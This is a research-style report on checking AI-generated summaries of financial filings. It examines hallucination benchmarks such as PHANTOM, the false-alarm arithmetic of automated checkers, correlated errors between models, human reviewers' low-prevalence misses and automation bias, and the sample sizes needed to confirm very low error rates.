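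Deciding what belongs on the list is difficult. Two leading models that graded the importance of the same medical details agreed barely more often than chance would predict, scoring 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. With written criteria, a different pair of models reached 0.66. A broker would need similar criteria for filings, and could start from the SEC staff's list of circumstances in which a small misstatement matters. *OmitEHR* (2026), a system for hospital records, instead learns from clinicians' summaries which sentences they would include, and separately checks whether the model's summary covers them. A broker could train such a system on its own analysts' summaries, though the system would also learn to leave out whatever they habitually overlooked.

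A fact can be hard to find in a summary that words it differently, so *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) checks for it indirectly. It replaces the fact in the source with a plausible alternative and measures whether the summary becomes less probable given the altered source. If changing Wexcombe's recovery from $96.2 million to $40 million makes no difference, the summary probably doesn't mention the amount. On 80 pairs of covered and omitted facts, the method scored between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is again chance, but someone still has to choose which fact to check.

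Both methods that Fox and colleagues developed failed when the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. The same could happen with Wexcombe if the summary mentioned the insurance recovery under cash flow but not alongside the 12.0% margin. The recovery would count as present, although a reader would have no reason to connect it with the margin. The list should therefore require the summary to explain that the 12.0% margin includes the recovery, not just to mention the recovery.

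## Do automatic checkers catch the errors that matter?

FinGround achieved 90.2% recall, just above the 87.5% that the broker needs, on a test that its own developers built. With so small a margin, a test that overstates recall even slightly could mislead the broker. Most other tests of checkers on financial text have produced lower scores. Some of these tests also contain clues that let a checker succeed without comparing the claim with the filing.

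### PHANTOM and the length of an answer

*PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can tell supported answers about SEC filings from unsupported ones. Each test item has a question, a passage of about 500 tokens from a filing, and an answer that is either correct or deliberately wrong. Meta's Llama 3.3-70B wrote both kinds of answer, and human experts validated some of the items. The researchers then surrounded each passage with more text from real filings, up to 30,000 tokens, and varied where the passage appeared.

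Models did worse as the text grew longer. *PHANTOM (NeurIPS 2025)*, a blog post by Thrift (2026), reports that Llama 3.3-70B had the best F1 score on the short passages, 0.916 out of 1, but this model had also written the answers. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking scored 0.882, higher than any commercial model tested, while a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters did little better than guessing.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because the wrong answers are much longer than the correct ones. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) compared 15,443 pairs of answers from *PHANTOM*. Wrong answers averaged 76.5 words and correct ones 35.0. Every wrong answer had at least 28 words, while at least half of the correct ones had 25 or fewer.

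A program could therefore flag every answer of 28 words or more without reading the filing. It would catch all the wrong answers and accept at least half of the correct ones, for an F1 score of at least 0.80. A high score on *PHANTOM* is thus weak evidence that a model read the filing, though this doesn't prove that any model judged answers by their length.

Length would be a useless clue to errors in the broker's summaries. For example, "The operating margin was 14.0%" is false for Wexcombe, but it is exactly as long as the true claim.

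### Which kinds of error get through

Chen and colleagues also created new errors to find out which kinds a checker misses. They prompted a model to write nine wrong answers to each of 454 questions, one for each kind of error. A separate verification step confirmed that 3,654 of the 4,085 usable answers were wrong; the other 431 were correct. A language-model checker then correctly classified 80.2% of the answers as right or wrong.

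Accuracy is a poor measure here because a program that flagged every answer would have scored 89.4%, the share of answers that were wrong. The checker was more useful than that, since the published figures imply that it flagged only about a dozen of the 431 correct answers. They also imply a recall of roughly 78%, which would mean finding 31 of the broker's 40 errors.

Recall varied widely with the kind of error:

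| Kind of error | Errors tested | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory | 452 | 5.3% |
| Numerical | 400 | 6.8% |
| Temporal, such as a wrong period | 441 | 11.1% |
| Wrong entity, such as a company or person | 357 | 17.6% |
| "Reasoning hallucination" | 453 | 23.6% |
| Unsupported inference | 454 | 26.4% |
| "Instruction drift" | 396 | 28.5% |
| Reasoning error | 400 | 38.2% |
| Similar to the original *PHANTOM* errors | 301 | 46.8% |

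Some of these categories overlap. For example, the checker labeled two-thirds of the "reasoning hallucinations" as unsupported inferences. The paper's figures for temporal errors are also inconsistent, since another set of results shows the same checker catching all of them.

A checker with these miss rates would miss about three of the broker's 40 errors if they were all wrong numbers, but 15 if they were all reasoning errors. A single recall figure therefore means little unless the test contains the same mix of errors as the broker's summaries.

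The checker rarely missed wrong numbers, which is encouraging, but it missed reasoning errors more than five times as often. A summary can contain a reasoning error even when its figures are correct, for example by drawing a false conclusion from one of them.

### A checker that has the correct answer

Chen and colleagues then rewrote the checker's instructions so that the model first classifies the answer as right or wrong, and only then assigns a kind of error. Accuracy rose to 95.6%.

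However, the new instructions tell the model to judge the answer against the question, the source and the correct answer. With the correct answer available, the model can compare the two short answers and ignore the filing. The broker has no correct version of each summary to give its checker.

The paper does not reproduce the first checker's instructions, so it is unclear whether that checker also had the correct answer, and how much of the improvement would remain if neither checker had it. If only the second checker had the correct answer, that advantage could explain the whole improvement. If both had it, the new instructions explain more of the improvement, but both scores are higher than a checker with only the filing would get.

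Two results suggest that the first checker may also have had access to the correct answer. Its miss rate stayed between 19% and 24% regardless of the source text's length, although Ji and colleagues had found that longer texts made detection harder. It was also better at catching small edits to the correct answer than large rewrites. Both results are consistent with the checker comparing answers rather than searching the filing, but they do not prove that it did.

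Part of the improvement could carry over to real use. The first checker almost never used two of the nine error labels, probably because its instructions did not offer them. A model choosing from an incomplete list may call an answer correct when no label fits, and deciding first whether there is an error avoids this problem. The missing labels can't explain the whole improvement, because accuracy on wrong entities also rose, from 72.9% to 92.3%, and the first checker did use that label.

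As in *PHANTOM*, a comparison text helped models in *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026). They detected altered financial text much better when they could compare it with the original than when they saw it alone. A summary checker falls between these conditions because it has the filing but not a correct summary. To measure the effect of the new instructions, researchers would need to rerun both checkers with only the question, the answer and the filing.

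### Close figures and large rewrites

The finding that small edits are easier to catch than large rewrites appears to conflict with the results for FinGround. Errors close to the truth were the hardest for FinGround to catch, and its recall fell to 71.4% when the wrong figure was within 5% of the right one.

The two studies measured closeness differently. Guo and colleagues measured the difference between two numbers, while Chen and colleagues measured how much of the wording had changed. These false versions of "Operating income was $577.5 million" show the difference:

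| False claim | Numerical error | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Operating income was $587.5 million." | 1.7% | One |
| "Operating income was $57.75 million." | 90% | One |
| "Lower wages lifted operating income." | None to measure | Most |

The first claim is close to the truth on both measures, while the second is close only in wording. A checker could easily catch the second and miss the first, and that result would be consistent with both studies.

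The tasks also differed. FinGround checks one claim at a time, and its allowance for rounding can let a nearly correct number pass. The other checker judged whole answers, so it had to interpret every statement in a heavily rewritten answer that may mix true and false ones. The way the researchers created the errors probably added to the difference, since their numerical errors were mostly short substitutions and the *PHANTOM*-style errors were long insertions.

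So the two studies probably don't conflict, but neither varied the size of a numerical error and the wording one at a time. Until a study does, the broker has reason to worry about both a slightly wrong profit figure and a plausible but false explanation.

Small changes of wording can also be hard to catch. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in conversations about Korean financial documents, mostly by editing a few words. GPT-5 caught 77.5% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79.5%. Among the smaller Qwen3 models, larger versions were better at catching wrong numbers but hardly better at catching misused financial terms. Korean financial vocabulary may pose special problems, but similar errors are possible in English, such as writing "net income" for "operating income".

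### Looking for errors inside a document

A company that drafts its MD&A with a model may want a checker to find contradictions within the draft. This is harder than checking a claim against a source, because the checker isn't told where to look. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on this task using 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese, with 4,123 planted errors. A model earned credit only if it quoted the faulty sentence and named the right kind of error.

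GPT-4o had the best F1 score, 48.34%. It found about two-thirds of the errors, but only 38% of its flags were right. One wrong flag marked "2025" as an impossible date. GPT-4o scored 52.33% on errors that need only general knowledge to catch, such as February 30, and 38.00% on reasoning errors, such as a growth rate that contradicts a table. Calculation errors had one of the lowest scores, 9.2%. Scores also fell sharply in long documents.

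A few of the planted errors were omissions. One sentence gave the price of coke, a fuel used in steelmaking, without its change since the previous week. GPT-4o scored 27.5% on omissions of this kind. A summary that gives Wexcombe's operating income without last year's figure has a similar omission.

GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it generated the errors and helped decide which ones to keep. Even so, two finance students scored 63.63% on a sample of 100 documents. He et al. ran the GPT models in May 2025, so the results are old. On a separate English set of 56 documents, the newer GPT-5 scored 53.38% and found half of the errors. Training raised Qwen3-14B's score on the main test from 43.15% to 53.85%.

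*FinAuditing* (2025) used real XBRL filings to study a related problem. Its three tasks cover the meaning of tagged items, the relationships between them and calculations that combine several of them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the finance model Fin-o1-14B all struggled to reason across documents and match items to the taxonomy. These models are too old to indicate what a checker can do in late 2026, but the results show that tags alone did not make checking easy.

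*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the financial statements of 43 large US companies. Panda changed one number in some of the statements by between 0.5% and 20% and asked the models whether the figures were consistent. In nine of the fourteen complete runs, the model flagged at least 95% of the correct statements as inconsistent.

The instructions may be largely to blame. They required models to check whether the listed items added up to each subtotal, but the statements did not show every item, so a correct subtotal could look wrong. Panda therefore presents the results as evidence about the test and its instructions, not as a ranking of models.

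One run caught all 62 errors with no false alarms. But many of the altered figures were recognizable by their format, such as $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions. After Panda rounded them, the same model's recall fell to 79.0%. With only 43 correct statements in the test, its true false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 8%.

Fixed rules had a similar problem with false alarms. A program that checked 15 accounting relationships flagged no correct statements and found 52.8% of the errors in the full collection. When Panda extended it to 30 relationships, it found every error but also flagged every correct statement.

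### A thousand false alarms

The broker's 500 summaries contain 40 wrong claims and 19,960 correct ones. Suppose a checker has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 5% of correct claims:

Errors found = 0.90 × 40 = 36

False alarms = 0.05 × 19,960 = 998

Share of flags that are real = 36 ÷ (36 + 998) ≈ 3.5%

Only about one flag in 29 marks a real error. On a test set in which half the claims are wrong, the same checker would have a precision of about 95%. Its precision is lower on the broker's summaries because they contain far more correct claims for every wrong one, and the checker flags some of those correct claims by mistake.

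A false alarm rate of 5% is realistic. Guo and colleagues report 6.1% for FinGround. About half of its false alarms involved cautious wording such as "may", and another 31% involved figures that a company had later restated, so the source contained both the old and new values. Cho and colleagues' results imply a rate of about 11% for GPT-5, which had a precision of 87.7% on a test set where half the answers were wrong. At those rates, GPT-5 would find 31 errors in the broker's claims and raise almost 2,200 false alarms, so only 1.4% of its flags would mark real errors.

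Lowering the false alarm rate makes a large difference even if recall stays at 90%:

| Correct claims wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 998 | 3.5% |
| 1% | 200 | 15% |
| 0.18% | 36 | 50% |

The checker with a 5% false-positive rate is still useful. Its 1,034 flags cover about 5% of the claims but 90% of the errors. A reviewer would need to read about 500 randomly chosen claims to find one error, compared with about 29 flagged claims. The benefit depends on whether reviewers keep examining each flag carefully after many false alarms.

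The broker could reduce false alarms by making the checker less sensitive, but the checker already misses four errors and can miss no more than five. The broker could instead address common causes of false alarms, for instance by giving the checker both the original and the restated figures.

### When two checkers miss the same error

A second checker may miss some of the four errors that the first one missed, because models tend to make some of the same mistakes, such as overlooking the words "in thousands". If each checker missed 10% of errors independently, both would miss only 1%, or 0.4 of the broker's 40.

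Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two models both accept:

Both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares each model misses, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. A correlation of 0 means one model's mistakes give no information about the other's. If the miss rates are equal, a correlation of 1 means the models always miss the same claims.

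The researchers tested 15 models with downloadable weights on general facts, reading comprehension and film reviews. The average correlation between the models' answers was about 0.25, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes. For two checkers that each miss 10% of errors, this gives:

0.10 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.09 = 3.25%

Together, the two checkers would therefore miss 1.3 of the broker's 40 errors, about three times as many as if their mistakes were independent. The second checker still catches most of the four errors that the first one missed. The correlation may be different for financial claims, and it may be higher when a checker judges text that a similar model wrote.

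Choosing models from different developers helped only slightly. Gorbett and colleagues also used probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations instead of its answer. With one kind of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share did not fall. Each model's own error rate also mattered, so an accurate checker from the same family can be better than a weak one from another.

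Better models may also share more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions with three wrong options, where two models choosing wrong options at random would agree a third of the time. When two models were both wrong, they agreed substantially on which wrong option to choose, and more accurate models tended to have more correlated errors. Adding many checkers therefore brings diminishing returns. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models provided about as much independent information as two.

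The broker also has to decide what to do when its two checkers disagree. The table assumes that each has 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, and that both their misses and their false alarms have a correlation of 0.25:

| Rule for flagging a claim | Errors found | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker only | 36 | 998 | 3.5% |
| Either checker flags it | 38.7 | 1,709 | 2.2% |
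| Both checkers flag it | 33.3 | 287 | 10.4% |

Requiring both checkers to flag a claim removes most of the false alarms but finds too few errors to meet the broker's target. Accepting a flag from either checker comfortably meets the target but produces about 700 more false alarms.

Some shared mistakes can be detected without knowing the right answer. The broker could ask each checker separately about "Wexcombe's operating income rose" and "Wexcombe's operating income did not rise". Exactly one is true, so if both checkers accept both statements, they have made the same mistake. With the adjusted answers, this test detected between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the dataset. It can't detect an error when both checkers accept the false statement and reject the true one.

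## Do human reviewers notice rare errors?

A checker with 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate would flag 1,034 claims for the broker's reviewers, 36 of them wrong. It would miss the other four of the season's 40 errors, so the reviewers would have to recognize at least 35 of the 36 it flagged to let no more than five through. Experiments on people who look for rare things suggest that few reviewers could do this.

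### Rare targets in pictures

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search for targets in images somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment but let half of their 20 young adult participants press an extra key to reverse their previous answer. All participants looked for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds, and pressed one key for "present" and another for "absent".

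| Screens with a tool | Tools missed, no corrections | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people often saw the rare tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. They doubted that this explained missed tumors, since radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray image. Later evidence suggests that professionals also miss rare targets in slower work. Radiologists missed 30% of cancers in the clinic but 12% when the same cases made up half of a test set, according to WBUR's *Breast Tumors, Like Guns In Luggage, Missed Because They’re Rare* (2011). The radiologists may also have paid more attention because they knew it was a test.

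People also tend to miss a target more often when its particular kind is rare. In a baggage-screening game, players found 92% of the banned items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Errors of all kinds together make up 0.2% of the broker's claims, so any one kind, such as a wrong reporting period, is even rarer.

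### A higher threshold for doubt

People might miss rare targets because rarity makes them worse at telling targets from everything else, or because it makes them demand stronger evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate these explanations. It found no reliable change in people's ability to recognize targets, but a large shift toward demanding more evidence. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average shift across published studies may be too high.

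A simple model shows how much damage a higher threshold can do. Suppose a reviewer compares each claim with the filing and forms an impression of how badly they disagree. On a scale of standard deviations, correct claims average 0 and wrong ones average 3, with normal variation around both. The reviewer flags every claim that scores above a threshold. To make as few mistakes as possible, counting a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad, the reviewer should choose:

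Threshold = 3/2 + ln((1 − p) ÷ p) ÷ 3

Here p is the prevalence of errors. The results are:

| Prevalence | Best threshold | Errors missed | Correct claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| 1% | 3.0 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 0.2% | 3.6 | 72% | 0.02% |

The reviewer's eyesight and knowledge are the same in every row. A reviewer who dislikes false alarms as much as misses does best with a threshold that misses most of the rare errors. Wolfe's volunteers missed 30% at 1% prevalence, compared with 51% in the model, so they seem to have raised their threshold less than would be optimal in the model.

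A broker should give more weight to a missed error than to a false alarm, because a missed error may mislead customers, while rechecking a correct claim takes a minute. If a miss is about 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold at 0.2% prevalence returns to 1.5. At that threshold, a reviewer who read all 20,000 claims would miss about three errors and raise about 1,300 false alarms, which meets the broker's target.

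Instructions alone may not lower the threshold. Fleck and Mitroff warned their volunteers that tools would be rare and urged them not to answer "absent" automatically, but those who could not correct their answers still missed 31% of the tools.

### From pictures to filings

Checking a summary means comparing a claim with a source, which is more like judging whether two photographs show the same person than like searching a picture. Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment on matching unfamiliar faces in which the low-prevalence effect appeared only when people were told after each answer whether they had been right. Across the visual search studies, such feedback was also associated with a larger effect. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people broadened their idea of the rare category and reported it more often.

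The laboratory figures may overstate how many errors reviewers of summaries would miss, because these reviewers rarely learn whether they were right. But feedback probably increases misses by revealing how rare the targets are, and a broker that tells its reviewers the model is 99.8% accurate gives them the same information.

Few of the experiments tested a prevalence below 1%, and none of the evidence above comes from financial text, so the size of the effect on reviewers of summaries is unknown. The broker has good reason to expect some effect, because its reviewers do repetitive work in which almost every answer is "correct".

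### Attempts to reduce the effect

Most attempts to reduce the effect have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. Other researchers showed people which parts of the image they had not yet looked at, but this made no difference.

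Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. For some students, the researchers scattered 50 extra screens with a T among 250 ordinary ones and gave feedback on the extra screens only. Those students found more of the rare Ts on the ordinary screens, without more false alarms. In a further experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the extra screens showed it. If this holds for text, planting scale errors in the broker's summaries would do little to help reviewers notice a missing insurance recovery.

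Supporters of human review expect responsibility to make people more careful, and some evidence supports them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that motivation helps. Becker and colleagues also describe an experiment in which recording people on video improved their detection overall but did not narrow the gap between rare and common targets. A reviewer under observation may therefore find more errors but still miss a disproportionate share of the rare ones.

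### Trust in the machine's answer

Reviewers may also trust model output too readily, the automation bias that the FRC warns about. They may follow wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Errors were common in this experiment, so rarity does not explain the result.

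The use of AI may only partly explain why reviewers miss errors. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's five answers, each marked right or wrong, and a grade of 5 out of 10 for the work. The teachers could work out from the marks that the fair grade was 8 in one version and 2 in another. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI system had.

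When the grade they reviewed was too low, the teachers' own grades were an average of 1.39 points from the fair grade if they believed a colleague had graded the work, and 1.59 points if they believed an AI had. The increase was 22% in the researchers' regression but only 14% in the raw averages. When the grade was too high, the AI label made no significant difference. The more important result for the broker may be that nearly half of a three-point error remained after expert review, even when AI wasn't mentioned.

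### Professionals who review AI output

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and about a quarter of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts noticed 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Noticing an error did not always lead to a correction. The experts revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

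*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a person who supervised a team of AI agents through three laboratory experiments. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that one group of agents made. These percentages don't measure how observant the person was, because the agents also checked each other and may have fixed many errors first.

Results were more favorable for medical records. The review *For the record* reports that human review reduced the rate of clinically significant errors in notes drafted by speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. An error rate that high gave reviewers good reason to read closely. The review adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a separate survey of clinicians, found that respondents checked on average 70% of what a model had drafted for them. Those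 who trusted the tools more tended to check less, and those who had seen errors tended to check more. If the broker's reviewers also check more when they have seen errors, a more accurate model will make them less thorough.

Auditors sometimes trust AI too little. Researchers asked auditors to write about their weakest or strongest skills, then gave them a valuation specialist's advice about an aggressive assumption by management. The advice was always sound, and only the specialist's reliance on AI varied (Illinois CPA Society, 2026). Auditors whose confidence in their skills was threatened tended to discount the AI-supported advice (Gies Business, 2026). A reviewer with that attitude might catch more of the broker's errors but also reject sound claims.

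No published experiment appears to have planted errors in a model's summary of a filing and counted how many of them auditors or analysts caught. Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, have proposed two related experiments. They predict that automation will make auditors less motivated and their judgment worse. Until someone runs a direct test, estimates for financial reviewers have to rely on studies of radiologists, teachers and students.

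### What finance staff report

Two companies that sell software to finance departments surveyed people about AI errors in 2026.

Workiva, which sells reporting software, surveyed 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, including 847 senior executives. Its press release, *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026), reports that 26% of the executives said internal audits had detected AI errors that reached outsiders or board members. Yet 84% were at least somewhat confident in AI output that nobody had reviewed. Workiva also polled 367 institutional investors, and 47% said they actively look for such errors, according to FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny*.

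Lagonsin (2026) reversed the main finding in a news report, *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds*, by writing that the audits had caught the errors before they reached outsiders. The figure of 26% is right and the sentence is plausible, so a reader would have to open the press release to notice the mistake.

Macabacus, which sells add-ins for Microsoft Office, surveyed its own users. In *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, Randall (2026) reports that 62% of respondents believed an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. Many of them chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed". The headline overstates the result, because respondents reported only what they believed and the figure also counts errors that never left the firm. Randall doesn't state how many of the 75,000 users replied.

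Both companies benefit if customers worry about AI errors. Their surveys also measure beliefs and recollections, not error rates. A company that published one wrong figure among 100,000 and a company that got half of its figures wrong would give Workiva the same answer. Such surveys are more useful as evidence about habits. Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI* cites a McKinsey survey in which only 27% of respondents whose organizations use generative AI said that employees review all of its output before use.

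### Errors that reached the public

The best-known public cases involve other kinds of documents than filings.

- **Bloomberg:** The New York Times reported in March 2025 that Bloomberg had corrected at least three dozen AI-generated summaries since the start of the year. These were summaries of its own news articles. Bloomberg said that 99% of its AI summaries met its editorial standards.
- **Deloitte:** In October 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of its fee for a government report. The report cited academic papers that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.
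- **KPMG:** An investigation found that a KPMG paper on the benefits of AI was full of AI hallucinations, according to Moon (2026), in *A report on the benefits of AI*.

Bloomberg's case is the closest to the broker's, because a model condensed a reliable source and some of the results were wrong. The Deloitte case shows that a large professional firm can publish fabricated material despite its review procedures, but it gives little idea of how often reviewers miss a wrong margin. A reader can discover that a cited paper doesn't exist by searching for it, but to disprove a margin, they have to find the right filing and recalculate it. Public cases therefore probably overrepresent invented citations relative to plausible wrong figures.

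### How accurate people are without a model

People also made mistakes when they copied figures from filings by hand. Chychyla and Kogan (2015) compared 30 accounting items for about 5,000 companies in Compustat, a commercial database, with the companies' 10-Ks and found significant differences. However, Compustat deliberately adjusts figures to make companies comparable, so a difference isn't necessarily an error and the comparison can't isolate the rate of human error.

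In tests by Jiang and colleagues, human experts gave wrong answers to 0.7% of questions that each concerned a single passage in a filing. That figure is a rough substitute for the error rate of the broker's reviewers. At that rate, reviewers who redid all 20,000 claims would wrongly dispute about 140 correct ones, more than three times the number of real errors. The true number would probably be lower, because the test questions were harder than most of the claims in a summary. Even so, when a reviewer disagrees with a very accurate model, the reviewer will often be wrong, so someone has to look at the filing again before changing the summary.

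The method people use to check data strongly affects how many errors remain. In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) had 195 students type 30 data sheets into a computer. Some then compared their entries with the sheets by eye, while others typed everything twice and software found the differences. The students who checked by eye left about 30 times as many errors as those who typed everything twice, and did not do significantly better than students who typed the data once without checking.

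### Review designs that may work better

Checking only flagged claims cuts the broker's queue from 20,000 to 1,034, or from 333 hours of work to 17 at a minute per claim. It also raises the prevalence of errors from 0.2% to 3.5%, which should make reviewers less reluctant to report them. But 3.5% is still within the range where most experiments found a strong effect of low prevalence. If reviewers missed 30% of the 36 wrong claims in the queue, they would catch 25. Including the 4 wrong claims that were never flagged, 15 errors would get through, three times the broker's limit. Reviewers could use some of the time saved to check each flagged claim more slowly.

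According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can make people rely too much on an AI's answer, but they reduce this overreliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link from a figure to its source table cell makes checking easier than a paragraph of reasoning does, and it let analysts in the FinGround pilot verify a figure in seconds. The University of Hamburg's *AI in auditing* describes a similar tool for auditors that links passages in a company's management report to the legal requirements they should meet. Neither kind of link reveals a fact that the summary omits.

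*Trusting the Tool* also notes that people rely less on an AI's recommendation if they have to decide before they see it. Before reading a summary, the reviewer could enter the main figures from the filing into a form, and software could then compare them with the summary. This resembles the double entry that worked so well for Barchard and Pace's students. Rare errors would be no harder to catch than common ones at the comparison stage, because the software's threshold for reporting a mismatch doesn't depend on how often mismatches occur. The reviewer could also note any one-off items, which would help expose the missing insurance recovery.

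**An independent second review.** Wolfe recommends a second trained reviewer because two people are less likely to make the same mistake than one, according to BWH Clinical & Research News (2022). In many European countries, two radiologists read each mammogram. If two reviewers each missed 30% of the broker's 40 errors independently, both would miss 3.6, which is within the limit. If their misses had a correlation of 0.25, as with the models that Gorbett and colleagues tested, both would miss 5.7.

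Whether two reviewers miss the same errors seems to depend on the kind of error. *Errors in visual search* found that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, so a second look has a fair chance of finding them. Hard-to-see targets are more likely to be missed again. A second reviewer may therefore catch a wrong digit that the first one skipped, but both may accept a margin that is missing its qualifier. Experiments have had mixed results on whether using two searchers reduces the low-prevalence effect. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planting known targets did no better than double screening.

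*Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which people classified images with AI advice. Of those warned about AI errors, 93% later said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of the others. Warnings are easy to add, but this result may not hold for a tool that makes one error in 500 claims, because the participants estimated that more than a fifth of the advice was wrong.

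Blind entry is the most promising of these designs for catching wrong figures, but it takes too long to apply to every claim. The broker could limit it to the five most important figures in each summary, such as operating income and its change from last year. That would be 2,500 figures, or about 42 hours of work at a minute each. The checker and the shorter queue would cover the other 35 claims in each summary.

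## Can a very low error rate be measured?

The calculations so far assume that the broker's 500 summaries contain 40 errors and that its checker finds 36 of them. A real broker knows only which claims the checker flagged and which errors reviewers confirmed, so it has to estimate how many other errors will reach customers.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen claims and finds no errors. The error rate may be zero, or the reviewer may have been lucky. If a share p of all claims is wrong, the chance that n random claims are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the error rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

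(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if the broker finds no errors in 300 claims, it can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below 1%, five times the 0.2% it assumed. It would need about 3,000 claims without an error to be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

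Auditors use the same arithmetic. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, describes an auditor who tests whether employees followed a control, such as getting approval before paying a bill. If the auditor can tolerate lapses in 5% of cases and finds none in 60, the risk that the true rate exceeds 5% is acceptably low. The rule of three gives the same limit, since 3/60 is 5%. A 5% limit can be reasonable in an audit because a missing approval does not necessarily make a figure wrong and the auditor has other tests to rely on. The broker can let through only five errors in 20,000 claims, or 0.025%, so it would need to find no errors in 12,000 claims.

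Even a model that meets its target will often fail such a test. If the true error rate is 0.05%, half the 0.1% target, a sample of 3,000 claims will be clean only 22% of the time. Each error in the sample raises the limit:

| Errors found | 95% upper limit | Limit for 3,000 claims | Claims needed to support 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.16% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 0.21% | 6,300 |
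| 3 | 7.8/n | 0.26% | 7,800 |

Estimating the error rate takes a larger sample than setting a limit on it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the approximate sample size as p/ε², where p is the error rate and ε is the standard error, a measure of how far the estimate typically falls from the truth. Estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error one-tenth of that rate takes ten million runs. The same relative precision for the broker's 0.2% would take 50,000 claims, or two and a half seasons of summaries.

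*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes this problem in a test of whether fine-tuning made a model less likely to write one kind of insecure code. The original and fine-tuned models each typically produced no failures in 2,000 runs. By the rule of three, both failure rates were below 0.15%, but this did not show whether the training had helped. Answering that by direct counting required a few hundred thousand runs. A program could grade those runs, but someone has to compare each of the broker's sampled claims with a filing.

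Large brokers can measure a low error rate at a lower cost per summary. According to IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish version of the international standard on audit sampling, the size of a large population has little if any effect on the sample size an auditor needs. A broker with 200,000 claims could also support an error-rate limit of 0.1% by checking about 3,000 of them, at a tenth of the cost per summary.

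### When the sample is not random or the reviewer is not perfect

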